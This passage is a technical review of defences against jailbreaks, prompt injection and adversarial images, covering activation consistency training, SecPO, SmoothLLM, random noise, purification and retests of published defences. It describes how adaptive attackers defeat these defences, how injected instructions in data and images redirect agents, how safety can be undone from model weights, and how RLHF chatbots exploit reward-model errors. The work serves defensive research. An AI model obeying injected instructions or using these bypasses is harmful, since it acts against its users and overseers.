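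$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t} \big\| h_\theta(p_{\text{wrapped}})[\ell,t] - h_{\theta_0}(p_{\text{clean}})[\ell,t] \big\|_2^2$$

where h[ℓ, t] is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, θ₀ denotes the original model, and θ the model in training. The sum covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, typically about six formatting markers just before the model begins to reason.

This loss is nearly the same as FARE's, with jailbreaks in place of pixel changes. It trains the model to be in the same state after a disguised request as the original model was after the plain one, without using any harmful answers or refusals. Information about what is harmful comes from the choice of training pairs, about 100 for each model.

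Shah and colleagues compared activation consistency training with an output-based version, which trains the model to respond to a disguised request with the same reasoning and answer it gave to the plain one. Both methods greatly reduced the success rate of a fixed set of jailbreaks, and activation training brought it to 4% or less on four of the five models. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model. These attackers succeeded nearly every time on undefended models and almost never on three of the models with activation training. Output training was a much less reliable defense against them.

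The same method can defend against prompt injection if the training pairs contain hidden instructions instead of disguised requests. On one benchmark of fixed attacks against GPT-OSS-20B, the attack success rate was 4.4% with output training and 29.6% with activation training. The ranking reversed against the trained attacker, which could adapt: the rates were 57.4% with output training and 37.0% with activation training. A developer who relied on the fixed benchmark would have chosen the defence that was weaker against adaptive attacks. On Gemma-4-E4B, neither defence withstood the adaptive injections.

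Activation training does better against jailbreaks than output training, perhaps partly because it acts before the reasoning starts. Shah and colleagues replaced the defended models' reasoning with text in which the undefended model had already decided to comply. Models with output training often followed this reasoning and gave the harmful answer, while models with activation training generally still refused. Their refusal therefore doesn't seem to depend on a learned line of safe reasoning, which an attacker could replace.

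Shah and colleagues also found that the training shifts the activations in roughly one direction. At the highest strength they tried, adding this direction to the original Qwen3-8B made it refuse almost all jailbreaks, but also about 21% of harmless requests. Subtracting the direction from the defended model made that model comply with most jailbreaks again, so anyone who has the weights can undo much of the protection without retraining. They did not test attackers with direct access to gradients.

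Like a stable image encoder, this training does not lower the baseline harm rate. If the original model would answer a harmful request stated plainly, the new model learns to answer the disguised version too.

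## Attackers who insert or rewrite content

Most robustness training starts from an input that the attacker did not choose and allows only small changes to it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected that real attackers rarely face such limits. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match must evade a copyright detector and keep the match watchable, but viewers will tolerate a cropped picture. A spammer can write any email that still delivers the advertisement, and a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything. Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing case of an attacker who had to make a change that nobody could notice. Knocking over a stop sign, for example, is a much easier way to confuse self-driving cars than altering it imperceptibly, the attack that researchers often imagined.

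A jailbreaker has about as much freedom as the spammer. They write the whole request, and the only constraint is that the answer must still contain the help they want. Someone who plants a prompt injection in a web page controls only part of what the model reads, but can write anything in that part. Neither attacker has to stay close to an original text.

Robustness to small changes can give very little protection against attackers who insert or rewrite content. The digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues kept 89% accuracy against changes within its perturbation budget. When Gilmer and colleagues let the attacker change the background pixels by any amount while leaving the digit clearly readable, accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a random line across the image also worked well, and typically took six tries.

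The simplest attack they discuss is to submit ordinary, unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. A defence that makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs is therefore easier to attack this way. The equivalent in misuse is to ask plainly for harmful help, which succeeds at the baseline harm rate.

A fair reply to this criticism is that an attacker with more freedom can also make every small change, so robustness to small changes is necessary for security, though not sufficient. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, also disagreed with his colleagues about ordinary mistakes, arguing that their number matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models.

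### Edits and insertions in text

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested directly whether training against edits protects against inserted content. They studied three kinds of text-scoring model. A retriever searches a large collection for passages relevant to a query. A reranker reads the query together with each of the retriever's top passages and reorders them by relevance. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. Failures are easy to define for these models, because an irrelevant passage should not rank first and a worse answer should not outscore a better one.

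Three of the attacks edit an existing text:

- Character edits insert, delete or swap characters and words.
- Gradient-guided swaps replace tokens using the model's gradients, much as GCG does.
- Fluent swaps use a language model to propose replacement words that fit the context.

Each step of the search tests 256 edited texts and keeps the best 16, for up to 512 steps. The other two attacks insert content. One puts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage or a good answer, and succeeds if the score rises. The other puts the user's query into an irrelevant passage, and succeeds if that passage then ranks first.

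Most of the defences add a penalty to the ordinary training loss whenever an altered text x′ gets a higher score s than the original x:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + w\,\max\big(0,\; s(x') - s(x)\big)^2$$

If an inserted advertisement raises a score from 2.0 to 2.5, the penalty is 0.25w. There is no penalty if the score falls. Embedding training instead uses one gradient step to find a harmful shift in the token embeddings, then trains the model to score texts correctly despite the shift, much as CAT does for chatbots.

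Tamber and colleagues trained each model at three strengths by varying w or the size of the embedding shift. The table gives the rank correlation between training strength and robustness. The signs for the insertion attacks are reversed so that a positive number always means stronger training went with greater robustness.

| Model | Attack | Character-edit training | Gradient-swap training | Embedding training | Insertion training |
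|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Character edits | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| | Gradient-guided swaps | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| | Fluent swaps | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| | Inserted sentence | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| | Inserted query | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| Reranker | Character edits | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.68 | −0.20 |
| | Gradient-guided swaps | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.38 | −0.06 |
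| | Fluent swaps | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| | Inserted sentence | −0.32 | −0.05 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| | Inserted query | −0.03 | 0.12 | −0.20 | 0.48 |
| Reward model | Character edits | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| | Gradient-guided swaps | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| | Fluent swaps | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| | Inserted sentence | 0.17 | 0.28 | −0.07 | 0.42 |

These correlations measure how consistently robustness rose, and a consistent rise can be small. Embedding training correlates at 0.58 with the retriever's resistance to inserted sentences, but at its greatest strength it lowered the attack success rate only from 31.2% to 27.0%. Insertion training at its greatest strength lowered the rate to 4.5%.

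The next table gives the actual results at medium strength. The first three columns show the average number of steps that edits took, counting failures as 512 steps, the maximum allowed. They show steps rather than success rates because edits succeeded in most attempts against every model listed (between 63% and 100%). The last two columns show attack success rates.

| Model and training | Character edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Fluent swaps | Inserted sentence | Inserted query |
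|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, none | 63 | 16 | 34 | 31.2% | 4.3% |
| Retriever, character edits | 161 | 20 | 39 | 29.5% | 3.5% |
| Retriever, insertion | 64 | 16 | 34 | 10.2% | 1.7% |
| Retriever, combined | 163 | 24 | 44 | 10.4% | 1.3% |
| Reranker, none | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1% | 3.1% |
| Reranker, character edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% | 3.1% |
| Reranker, insertion | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
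| Reranker, combined | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Reward model, none | 98 | 94 | 49 | 2.3% | – |
| Reward model, character edits | 256 | 176 | 71 | 1.8% | – |
| Reward model, insertion | 163 | 142 | 74 | 0.03% | – |
| Reward model, combined | 276 | 272 | 83 | 0.03% | – |

Protection transferred poorly between character edits and insertions for the reranker. Training on character edits more than doubled the work needed to fool it with character edits, but inserted sentences succeeded slightly more often than before. Training on insertions almost eliminated successful insertions but left the reranker slightly easier to fool with edits of every kind. The amount of text changed can't fully explain this, because 512 edits are enough to rewrite most of a passage. A model can apparently learn to ignore garbled or substituted words without learning to ignore a well-formed sentence that doesn't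 belong.

Reward models were an exception. Insertion training made all three kinds of edit harder, and it helped more than embedding training did. It isn't clear why reward models differ from rerankers here.

Combined training, which mixes character edits, gradient-guided swaps, embedding shifts and insertions, kept most of the protection that each method gave separately. It also slightly improved the retriever's and reranker's ordinary performance. But none of the models became secure, and fluent swaps still succeeded in 97% of attempts against the reward model with combined training. A shorter search would have missed much of this weakness. Against a retriever with strong character-edit training, character edits succeeded 9% of the time in a 128-step search with fewer candidates and 78% of the time in the full search.

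The models in this comparison have at most 3 billion parameters, and none of the attacks is designed to elicit harmful text. The results are relevant to misuse mainly because embedding perturbations and gradient-guided swaps are also standard in training chatbots to resist jailbreaks, and neither reliably protected these models against inserted content.

### Reward models under optimisation

Reward models face a persistent attacker even when nobody intends an attack. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a chatbot π to write answers y that the reward model r scores highly:

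$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the chatbot has moved from its original version, π₀. The optimisation favours high-scoring answers, whether they deserve the score or exploit an error in r. Suppose the reward model gives a good answer 6 points and mistakenly gives a useless, padded answer 8. Training then favours padding, and thousands of updates amount to a long search for such mistakes. The chatbot writes whole answers, so the number of edits is unlimited, and only the penalty β discourages it from moving far from π₀.

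Tamber and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with an ordinary reward model and with reward models that had received combined training. At the higher of two values of β, a judge model preferred answers from the chatbot trained with the medium-strength robust reward model in 46% of comparisons, and answers from the one trained with the ordinary reward model in 40%. At the lower value, the figures were 46% and 43%. The chatbots trained with the robust reward model also stayed closer to the original version, which suggests that they exploited fewer reward-model errors.

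Some robustness seems to have transferred from artificial edits and insertions to an optimiser that could write anything, although the benefit was small. Greater accuracy seems unlikely to explain the improvement, because the reward model with the strongest adversarial training gave about the same improvement but was hardly more accurate than the ordinary one on standard tests.

### Human jailbreakers over several turns

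People can also change their approach in response to each answer. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, asked experienced testers to jailbreak four defended versions of Llama-3-8B through an ordinary chat interface. Up to three testers tried each of 240 harmful requests, and each tester had 30 minutes per request. The automated column below shows how often at least one of six single-turn attacks succeeded.

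| Defence | Automated attacks | Human testers |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Targeted latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0% | 70.4% |

DeRTa trains a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Cygnet is a commercial model that uses circuit breakers. Its automated figure comes from its developers' own tests, which may have used different settings.

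The automated results were a poor guide to how well the defenses held up against human testers. Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training looked almost equally strong against automated attacks, but the testers broke latent adversarial training on many more requests. Cygnet looked better than the open circuit-breaker model against automated attacks but did worse against the testers.

Li and colleagues warn against treating the two columns as a controlled comparison. The testers could hold long conversations, adjust the randomness of the answers and spend far more effort, but two of the automated attacks had access to the model's weights. The grading favoured the defences, because a human jailbreak counted only if a reviewer and a classifier both confirmed it. About 92% of the successful jailbreaks took more than one turn, which fits the suggestion that refusal training on short exchanges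 doesn't prepare a model for conversations in which each message looks harmless. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the extra turns and how much from human ingenuity, because nobody limited the testers to a single message.

### Longer reasoning and ambiguous policies

A defence that works without anticipating particular attacks would avoid much of this difficulty. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether longer reasoning could provide such a defence. They varied how much computation OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini used before answering, and did no adversarial training for the tasks.

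Longer reasoning helped most when the rules were clear. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker urged it to answer 42. In another, it looked up a fact on a web page that contained instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". On many such tasks, the attack success rate approached zero as the model reasoned longer.

For misuse, however, more reasoning did not reliably lower the attacker's success rate. The attacker, a second language model, repeatedly reworded harmful requests and often found a version that the safety policy did not clearly forbid. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model under attack to a judge and the policy to the law. More time helps a judge apply a clear law but does not close loopholes in it.

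Rewriting also undermines adversarial training's assumption that a perturbation leaves the correct output unchanged. For images, trainers choose a perturbation set small enough that the correct label stays the same, but a reworded request may have a different correct response. For example, a request for help plagiarising an essay can become a question about how teachers detect plagiarism, and it isn't obvious that a model should refuse to answer that. Human graders also disagreed about some of the answers to reworded requests, so some of the measured attack successes may be answers that a reasonable policy would allow.

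The benefit of reasoning also depends on whether the attacker can read it. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that longer reasoning makes smaller open models more robust when the reasoning is hidden, but less robust when the attacker can read it. A plausible reason is that every extra step is another chance to write something harmful. If the chance were 0.1% at each step, the chance of at least one harmful step would be 63% after 1,000 steps.

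On images, reasoning seems to make models much more robust only when combined with ordinary robustness training. On adversarially perturbed images, the most reasoning that OpenAI tried lowered the attack success rate against a version of o1 only from 46% to 39%. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, ran the same kind of test on an open reasoning model, InternVL 3.5. Longer reasoning made the model only a little more robust at first, but substantially more robust after they retrained its image encoder with FARE's method. They argue that a model can reason its way past an attack only if it still perceives the image well enough to follow instructions about it. The attacks in their test made the model mislabel images, so the result doesn't establish that combining reasoning with robustness training would prevent jailbreaks.

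### Jailbreak resistance and prompt injection

Resisting jailbreaks requires judging what is being requested, while resisting injections requires tracking who requested it, so a model can do either one without the other. A model that refuses every harmful request may still obey an instruction hidden in an email, because the instruction can look harmless. Forwarding a message, for example, is a normal task for an assistant, and it does damage here only because the user never asked for it. A model that follows only its user's instructions may still help that user commit a crime.

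The two could still be correlated in practice, since careful training might improve both. Activation consistency training gives some reason for doubt, since it worked far better against trained jailbreakers than against trained injectors, even when its training pairs contained injections. Answering the question directly would require measuring both rates under adaptive attack in a large and varied set of models.

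Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, trained models against injection alone and explicitly left jailbreaks out of their threat model. They assume that the application labels each piece of text as trusted or untrusted. Each training example contains a user's task, some data, and an injected instruction in the data. Let x be the input without the injection and x′ the input with it, A the original model's answer to the user's task, and B its answer to the injected one. For any answer y, let R(y) be the probability that the model in training gives y after x′, divided by the probability that the original model gives y after x. The loss is

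$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log R(A) - \beta \log R(B)\big)$$

where β is a positive constant and σ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the first answer becomes more likely and the second less likely, in both cases relative to how the original model behaves without an attack. An earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, used the same formula but divided by the original model's probabilities after x′, which ties the new model to the old one's behaviour under attack. The change brings the method close to FARE, which also takes the original model's response to a clean input as the target.

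The second improvement was a stronger attack during training. For each example, an automated search based on PAIR tried 240 injections against Llama-3.1-8B and kept the best. Chen and colleagues then reused the saved injections to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B, with these attack success rates:

| Test | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 98.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
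| Genetic search, 800 attempts | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Tree search, 800 attempts | 100% | 90.1% | 12.5% |
| Trained attacker, 10 attempts | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| Genetic search on tool-using tasks, 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Fixed injections in realistic agent tasks | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |

None of the three adaptive attack methods appeared in training. The stronger training attacks and the newer loss both mattered. With the stronger attacks but the older loss, genetic search in the second row succeeded 60.9% of the time. The model's performance on ordinary tasks barely changed.

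The attacker's goals also changed between training and testing. The injected instructions in training were ordinary tasks, such as making an anagram of "fire", while the agent tests included injections meant to steal a customer's address or falsify a medical diagnosis. Robustness therefore transferred from harmless goals to harmful ones, more clearly than in any of the image experiments. This probably worked because a model can ignore instructions in untrusted material whatever their purpose. By the same reasoning, the training offers no obvious protection against harmful requests from the user.

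Most of the remaining successful attacks presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one, a project's documentation said the tests would pass only if the assistant also wrote and ran insecure code, and the model did so while fixing the problem the user had asked about. As with ambiguous misuse policies, the attacker succeeds by making it unclear whether the rule applies.

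Chen and colleagues also tried perturbing embeddings, which takes less compute than searching for written injections. They combined this with the older loss on Llama-3.1-8B. In all six versions, injections from fixed templates succeeded more often (2.2% to 7.0%) than after training on fixed text (1.8%), and some versions also lost much of their general ability. This agrees with the weak effect of embedding training on insertions in text scoring models, but the test favoured the fixed-text defence, which was trained on similar templates and failed under adaptive attack.

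### Readable instructions in images

An attacker can also write instructions inside a picture. The FigStep jailbreak presents a harmful request as readable text in an image, and the benchmark MM-SafetyBench includes pictures of this kind. Pixel budgets matter little here, because black letters on a white background change some pixels by their full range. As the HADES results suggested, a robust encoder may stop some of these attacks only because it recognizes text poorly.

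McDonald and colleagues put an insulting message into a photograph as readable text, then let an attacker make faint changes to the image, up to 16/255 per pixel, to get a chatbot to repeat the message. In half of the trials, the user's prompt told the chatbot to ignore any text in the picture. They measured resistance by the attacker's loss, which is higher when the chatbot is less likely to repeat the message.

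The instruction to ignore the text did not help ordinary LLaVA, and the attack succeeded within 300 steps. With a FARE encoder, the instruction made almost no difference (the loss was 7.2 with it and 7.0 without). With the much more thoroughly trained model from *Double Visual Defense*, the instruction raised the loss from 12.4 to 21.1. Poor reading can't explain that increase, because the encoder and the picture were the same with and without the instruction. Robustness to pixel changes thus seems to have helped the model follow a rule about inserted text. But each result averages only two runs, and no test used the readable text without the pixel attack.

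SecPO training used no images, but it protected Qwen3.6-27B against readable instructions written on top of pictures. In an adaptive attack with up to 1,600 attempts, the undefended model leaked private information in every case and made unauthorised tool calls in 96%. The SecPO version did neither in any case. It could still read scanned documents, answering 95.2% of questions about them correctly, compared with 96.0% before the training. For this attack, training on the same kind of content in another medium was enough.

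### Training on varied attacks

A developer can respond to these failures by training on more kinds of attack. Combined training worked for text scoring models, and MixAT, which adds embedding perturbations to paraphrased requests, worked for chatbots. The loss of protection against any single attack was modest, despite the theoretical trade-offs between perturbation types. Gradient-guided swaps took an average of 151 steps against the combined reranker, compared with 178 against one trained on those swaps alone.

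SecPO suggests that the range of content used in training matters more than the number of attack algorithms. It trained with a single search method that could write any injection, and the protection extended to three other methods. It also extended to GCG, which succeeded in only 5.8% of cases against the Llama version even with access to the weights. The reranker's character-edit training, by contrast, never included a complete, fluent sentence in the wrong place. A developer with limited computing power would probably do better to widen the set of perturbations than to add more methods for searching the same set.

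This still leaves attacks that the developer has not thought to include, such as long conversations, and the searches take a lot of compute. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with SecPO took 18 hours on 16 high-end GPUs. For misuse, a developer who generates thousands of borderline rewordings must also decide, before training, which ones the model should refuse.

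## Random noise and retesting with stronger attacks

Random noise is about as general as a defence can be, because it does not require developers to guess what attackers will do, as training on more kinds of attack does. If an adversarial input works only because its pixels or characters are exactly right, random changes can spoil it even if the defender never learns what the attacker wanted. Noise is also hard to test, because it disrupts the search testers use to find weaknesses. A low attack success rate may therefore reflect a poor search rather than a strong defence.

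### SmoothLLM

GCG usually produces a string of near-gibberish, which the attacker adds to the end of a harmful request. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that randomly changing a tenth of the string's characters could bring the attack's success rate below 1%.

Their defence makes N copies of the user's prompt, replaces a random q% of the characters in each copy, and runs the model on all of them. A judge, which may be another model or a simple text check, marks each answer as harmful or harmless. The system returns a randomly chosen answer from the majority, and a tie counts as harmless.

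The accompanying guarantee assumes that the attack string is *k-unstable*, meaning that it stops working once at least k of its characters have changed. Suppose a prompt has m characters, of which s belong to the attack string, and the defence replaces r of the m. The attack survives in a copy only if fewer than k of the replaced characters belong to the attack string. Ignoring the small chance that a replacement matches the original character, a single copy is therefore harmless with probability

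$$\alpha = 1 - \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \frac{\binom{s}{j}\binom{m-s}{r-j}}{\binom{m}{r}}$$

and the vote comes out harmless with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

If a defence replaces 4 characters in a 20-character prompt, there are 4,845 ways to choose their positions. When the last 10 characters are the attack string, 210 of these choices leave it untouched and 1,200 change one of its characters. If two changes are enough to break the attack string, the other 3,435 choices produce a harmless copy, so α is 71%. Voting raises the chance of stopping the attack to 80% with three copies and 96% with ten.

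Voting helps only if most copies are harmless. If α were 40%, a vote among eleven copies would come out harmless 25% of the time, which is worse than using one copy.

The defence cut GCG's success rate from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both when it swapped characters in more than six copies. PAIR, which writes its jailbreaks in ordinary language, was harder to stop. Its success rate fell by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4.

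The difference makes sense, because a few typing errors don't change a persuasive cover story. A defender could add enough noise to make the story unreadable, but that would make honest requests unreadable too. Even changing 5% of the characters in each of 20 copies of a prompt lowered Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) calls this trade-off unfavourable and proposes random changes that preserve a prompt's meaning. Such changes should keep honest requests usable, but they may also preserve the cover story.

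### A guarantee based on averages

The assumption of k-instability isn't quite true of GCG either. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how often attack strings still worked after i random changes. On Llama 2, the success rate declined gradually, roughly as

$$0.292\,e^{-0.376\,i} + 0.013$$

so it never reaches zero, however many characters change. They therefore replace the strict assumption with a looser one, under which a string may survive k or more changes with a probability of at most ε. For ε = 5%, the curve gives k = 6. PAIR's prompts need a higher k for the same ε.

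In their worked example, the prompt has 240 characters, the attack string makes up 100 of them, and the defence replaces 24. A single copy is harmless at least 93% of the time. They recommend ten copies to reach a 95% guarantee. But by the formula above, three copies would give nearly 99%, and ten would fail about once in 50,000 attacks.

That last figure is too optimistic, because it assumes every attack string has the same small chance of surviving, while the curve is an average over many strings. Suppose 95 strings in 100 always fail after six changes and the other 5 always survive. The average survival rate is still 5%, but voting does nothing against those five strings, since every copy of them works. The defence then holds at most 95% of the time, however many copies it uses. An attacker who knows about the defence would look for the strings that survive.

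Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who does not adapt to the random copies. Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive attack. Because GCG needs gradients, which random character changes do not provide, they attacked a substitute defence that adds randomness to the tokens instead, then used the resulting strings against the real defence. These strings worked no better than ordinary GCG strings. This is weak evidence that the defence resists adaptive attacks, because the strings had to transfer from the substitute and because noise already works best against attacks like GCG. A more natural adaptive attack would search for fluent prompts and keep those that still work after the noise is added.

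### Random variation and repeated attempts

Randomness can also help an attacker, who may submit the same prompt many times and needs only one harmful answer. A defence that holds 96% of the time, like the ten copies in the small example, has about a 57% chance of failing at least once in 20 independent attempts. Reported results usually cover only one attempt per harmful request, so they don't show this risk. A service can limit or monitor repeated attempts, but part of the protection then comes from those measures rather than from the defence.

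Random noise may make a model's output more toxic even without an attacker. In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of the pixel range to harmless pictures, then paired the pictures with text openings from RealToxicityPrompts. The share of toxic continuations rose from 34.8% to 44.1% in MiniGPT-4, from 50.5% to 57.2% in InternVL2 and from 57.7% to 60.1% in LLaVA. These models had seen few noisy pictures in training, and their safety training may work less well on unfamiliar input.

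### Noise added to images

Malik and colleagues found that random noise can protect a vision-language model from an attack on its captions. They took LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder and added noise to each picture just before the model processed it. Performance under attack rose from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, and captions of clean pictures were barely worse.

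Their explanation is that a clean photograph's features lie in a region the encoder learned from many similar pictures, so a little random noise leaves them near the features of those pictures. An attacked picture's features lie in an unusual place, and noise tends to move them back towards the clean picture's features. Noise raised the average cosine similarity between the features of attacked and clean pictures from 0.53 to 0.71. The angle between them fell from about 58 to 45 degrees, so most of the displacement remained. In their adversarially trained model, the similarity was already about 0.95 without noise, and noise barely changed it.

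An attacker who expects noise can prepare for it by looking for a perturbation that works on average over many noisy versions of the picture:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{n}\big[L(x+\delta+n)\big]$$

where n is the random noise and L is the loss that the attacker wants to raise. The defence survived this attack as well. Even so, Malik and colleagues state that the protection does not extend to fully adaptive attackers with white-box access, and recommend noise only where the attacker does not know how the service processes its images. Their tests also measured captions and answers to questions. With harmful text, a defender would have to weigh the disrupted attacks against the increase in toxic output that Wang and colleagues found on harmless pictures.

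### Training on noise and purifying pictures

Wang and colleagues tried to remove that side effect by fine-tuning the image encoders of three models on 2,000 safety examples and 4,467 ordinary ones, with Gaussian noise added to most of the images. This took about three hours on one GPU. Afterwards, noise made little difference to two of the models, and the baseline harm rate fell in all three.

The training protected much less against images optimised for harm. The table gives the share of toxic continuations after training, first without an attack and then with an adversarial image at 32/255. The last column adds purification.

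| Model after noise training | Harmless picture | Same with random noise | Adversarial image | Adversarial image, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 29.9% | 34.5% | 70.6% | 33.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 43.6% | 42.3% | 62.5% | 43.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 16.0% | 16.5% | 53.7% | 13.6% |

Before the training, an adversarial image at this budget raised MiniGPT-4's rate by 24.6 points, from 34.8% to 59.4%. After the training, it raised the rate by 37.7 points, from 16.0% to 53.7%. The comparison is rough, since the adversarial images may not have been the same. But the lower rate under attack after training clearly comes from the lower baseline and is no sign of robustness to the attack. Tolerance of random noise did not transfer to optimised perturbations of a similar size, as expected from the geometry of high-dimensional images.

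Purification tries to close this gap by turning the attack into noise. The method, DiffPure, adds a little noise to the picture and then reconstructs it with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. With few reconstruction steps, some of the attacker's pattern remains. Wang and colleagues found that this remainder is distributed much like Gaussian noise, which the newly trained models can tolerate.

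Results from MiniGPT-4 without noise training fit this account. Purification brought the toxic share to about 45% at attack budgets of 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255, almost exactly the level that plain noise produced. The purifier had removed the advantage of optimising the image but not the damage done by noise. Models needed both noise training and purification to return to their baseline, which for LLaVA was still a toxic share of 43.6%.

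The main experiments purify images that the attacker optimised without accounting for the purifier. An attacker who knows about the purifier can include it in the search, as in the averaging attack above. Until someone runs that attack with enough computation, the last column measures protection only against attackers who do not know how the defence works.

### A single attack and an ensemble

The effect of a stronger search is easiest to see when the model, the pictures and the pixel budget stay the same. Malik and colleagues ran two attacks on LLaVA with a pixel budget of 8/255. The single attack takes 100 gradient steps to make one reference caption or answer less likely. The ensemble, their strongest attack, tries several references and then retries the pictures on which it failed.

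| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, no attack | Captions, single attack | Captions, ensemble | VQAv2, single attack | VQAv2, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 26.3% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 35.7% | 19.1% |
| AdvXL-H | 82.9 | 54.7 | 32.9 | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 45.3% | 37.6% |

LLaVA with FARE kept 45% of its clean caption score under the single attack and 15% under the ensemble. A developer who saw only the first result might have called the encoder fairly robust to perturbations twice as large as those it was trained on.

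The weaker attack also gave the wrong comparison between defences. On VQAv2, FARE and AdvXL-H looked equally good under the single attack but differed by 11 points under the stronger ensemble. This is probably because a weak search fails for many reasons unrelated to the defence, which makes different models look alike. Even the undefended model answered a quarter of the questions correctly under the single attack, though it showed no robustness under the ensemble.

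Prompt-based defences fared worst in the retest. Earlier work, using the single attack, had reported that LLaVA became more robust when its instructions warned of possible tampering or began with a random string. When Malik and colleagues retested these instructions with the ensemble, they found only marginal gains with the ordinary encoder, though the instructions gave some extra help to models whose encoders were already robust.

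The ensemble may not have found the worst possible images, so its scores, like the single attack's, are upper limits on the models' true robustness.

### "The Attacker Moves Second"

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) applied the same reasoning to language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They retested twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and chose for each one an attack that they thought likely to defeat it. The defences fall into four groups:

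- Three work through the prompt. Spotlighting marks off the text that the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a piece of text optimised to prevent harmful answers.
- Three change the model by training. They are circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign.
- Four put a separate filter in front of or behind the model. They are Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
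- Two depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel checks whether a piece of text stops a model from repeating a secret key. MELON runs the assistant a second time with a different task and looks for actions that occur in both runs.

The automated attacks all propose prompts, score the results, keep the best and try again. In one version, a language model is trained with reinforcement learning to write better attacks, with five attempts in each of 32 sessions per target. In another, a language model rewrites earlier attempts in a genetic search of up to 800 queries. More than 500 people also took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

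The reinforcement learning attack succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against RPO and 100% against circuit breakers, and in every case tested against StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it made the model perform the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. Circuit breakers had already done badly against attacks that rewarded harmful content.

Nasr and colleagues tested the other eight on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant uses tools such as email and a calendar while reading material that may contain injected instructions. The next table compares the benchmark's fixed attack with the genetic search. All rows use Gemini 2.5 Pro except the last two, because Meta-SecAlign is a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B.

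| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack | Genetic search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI Detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
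| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| None (Llama 3.3 70B) | 57% | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 73% | 5% | 96% | 37 |

(The developers of Meta-SecAlign had reported 2% against the fixed attack. The medians leave out targets that the search never broke.)

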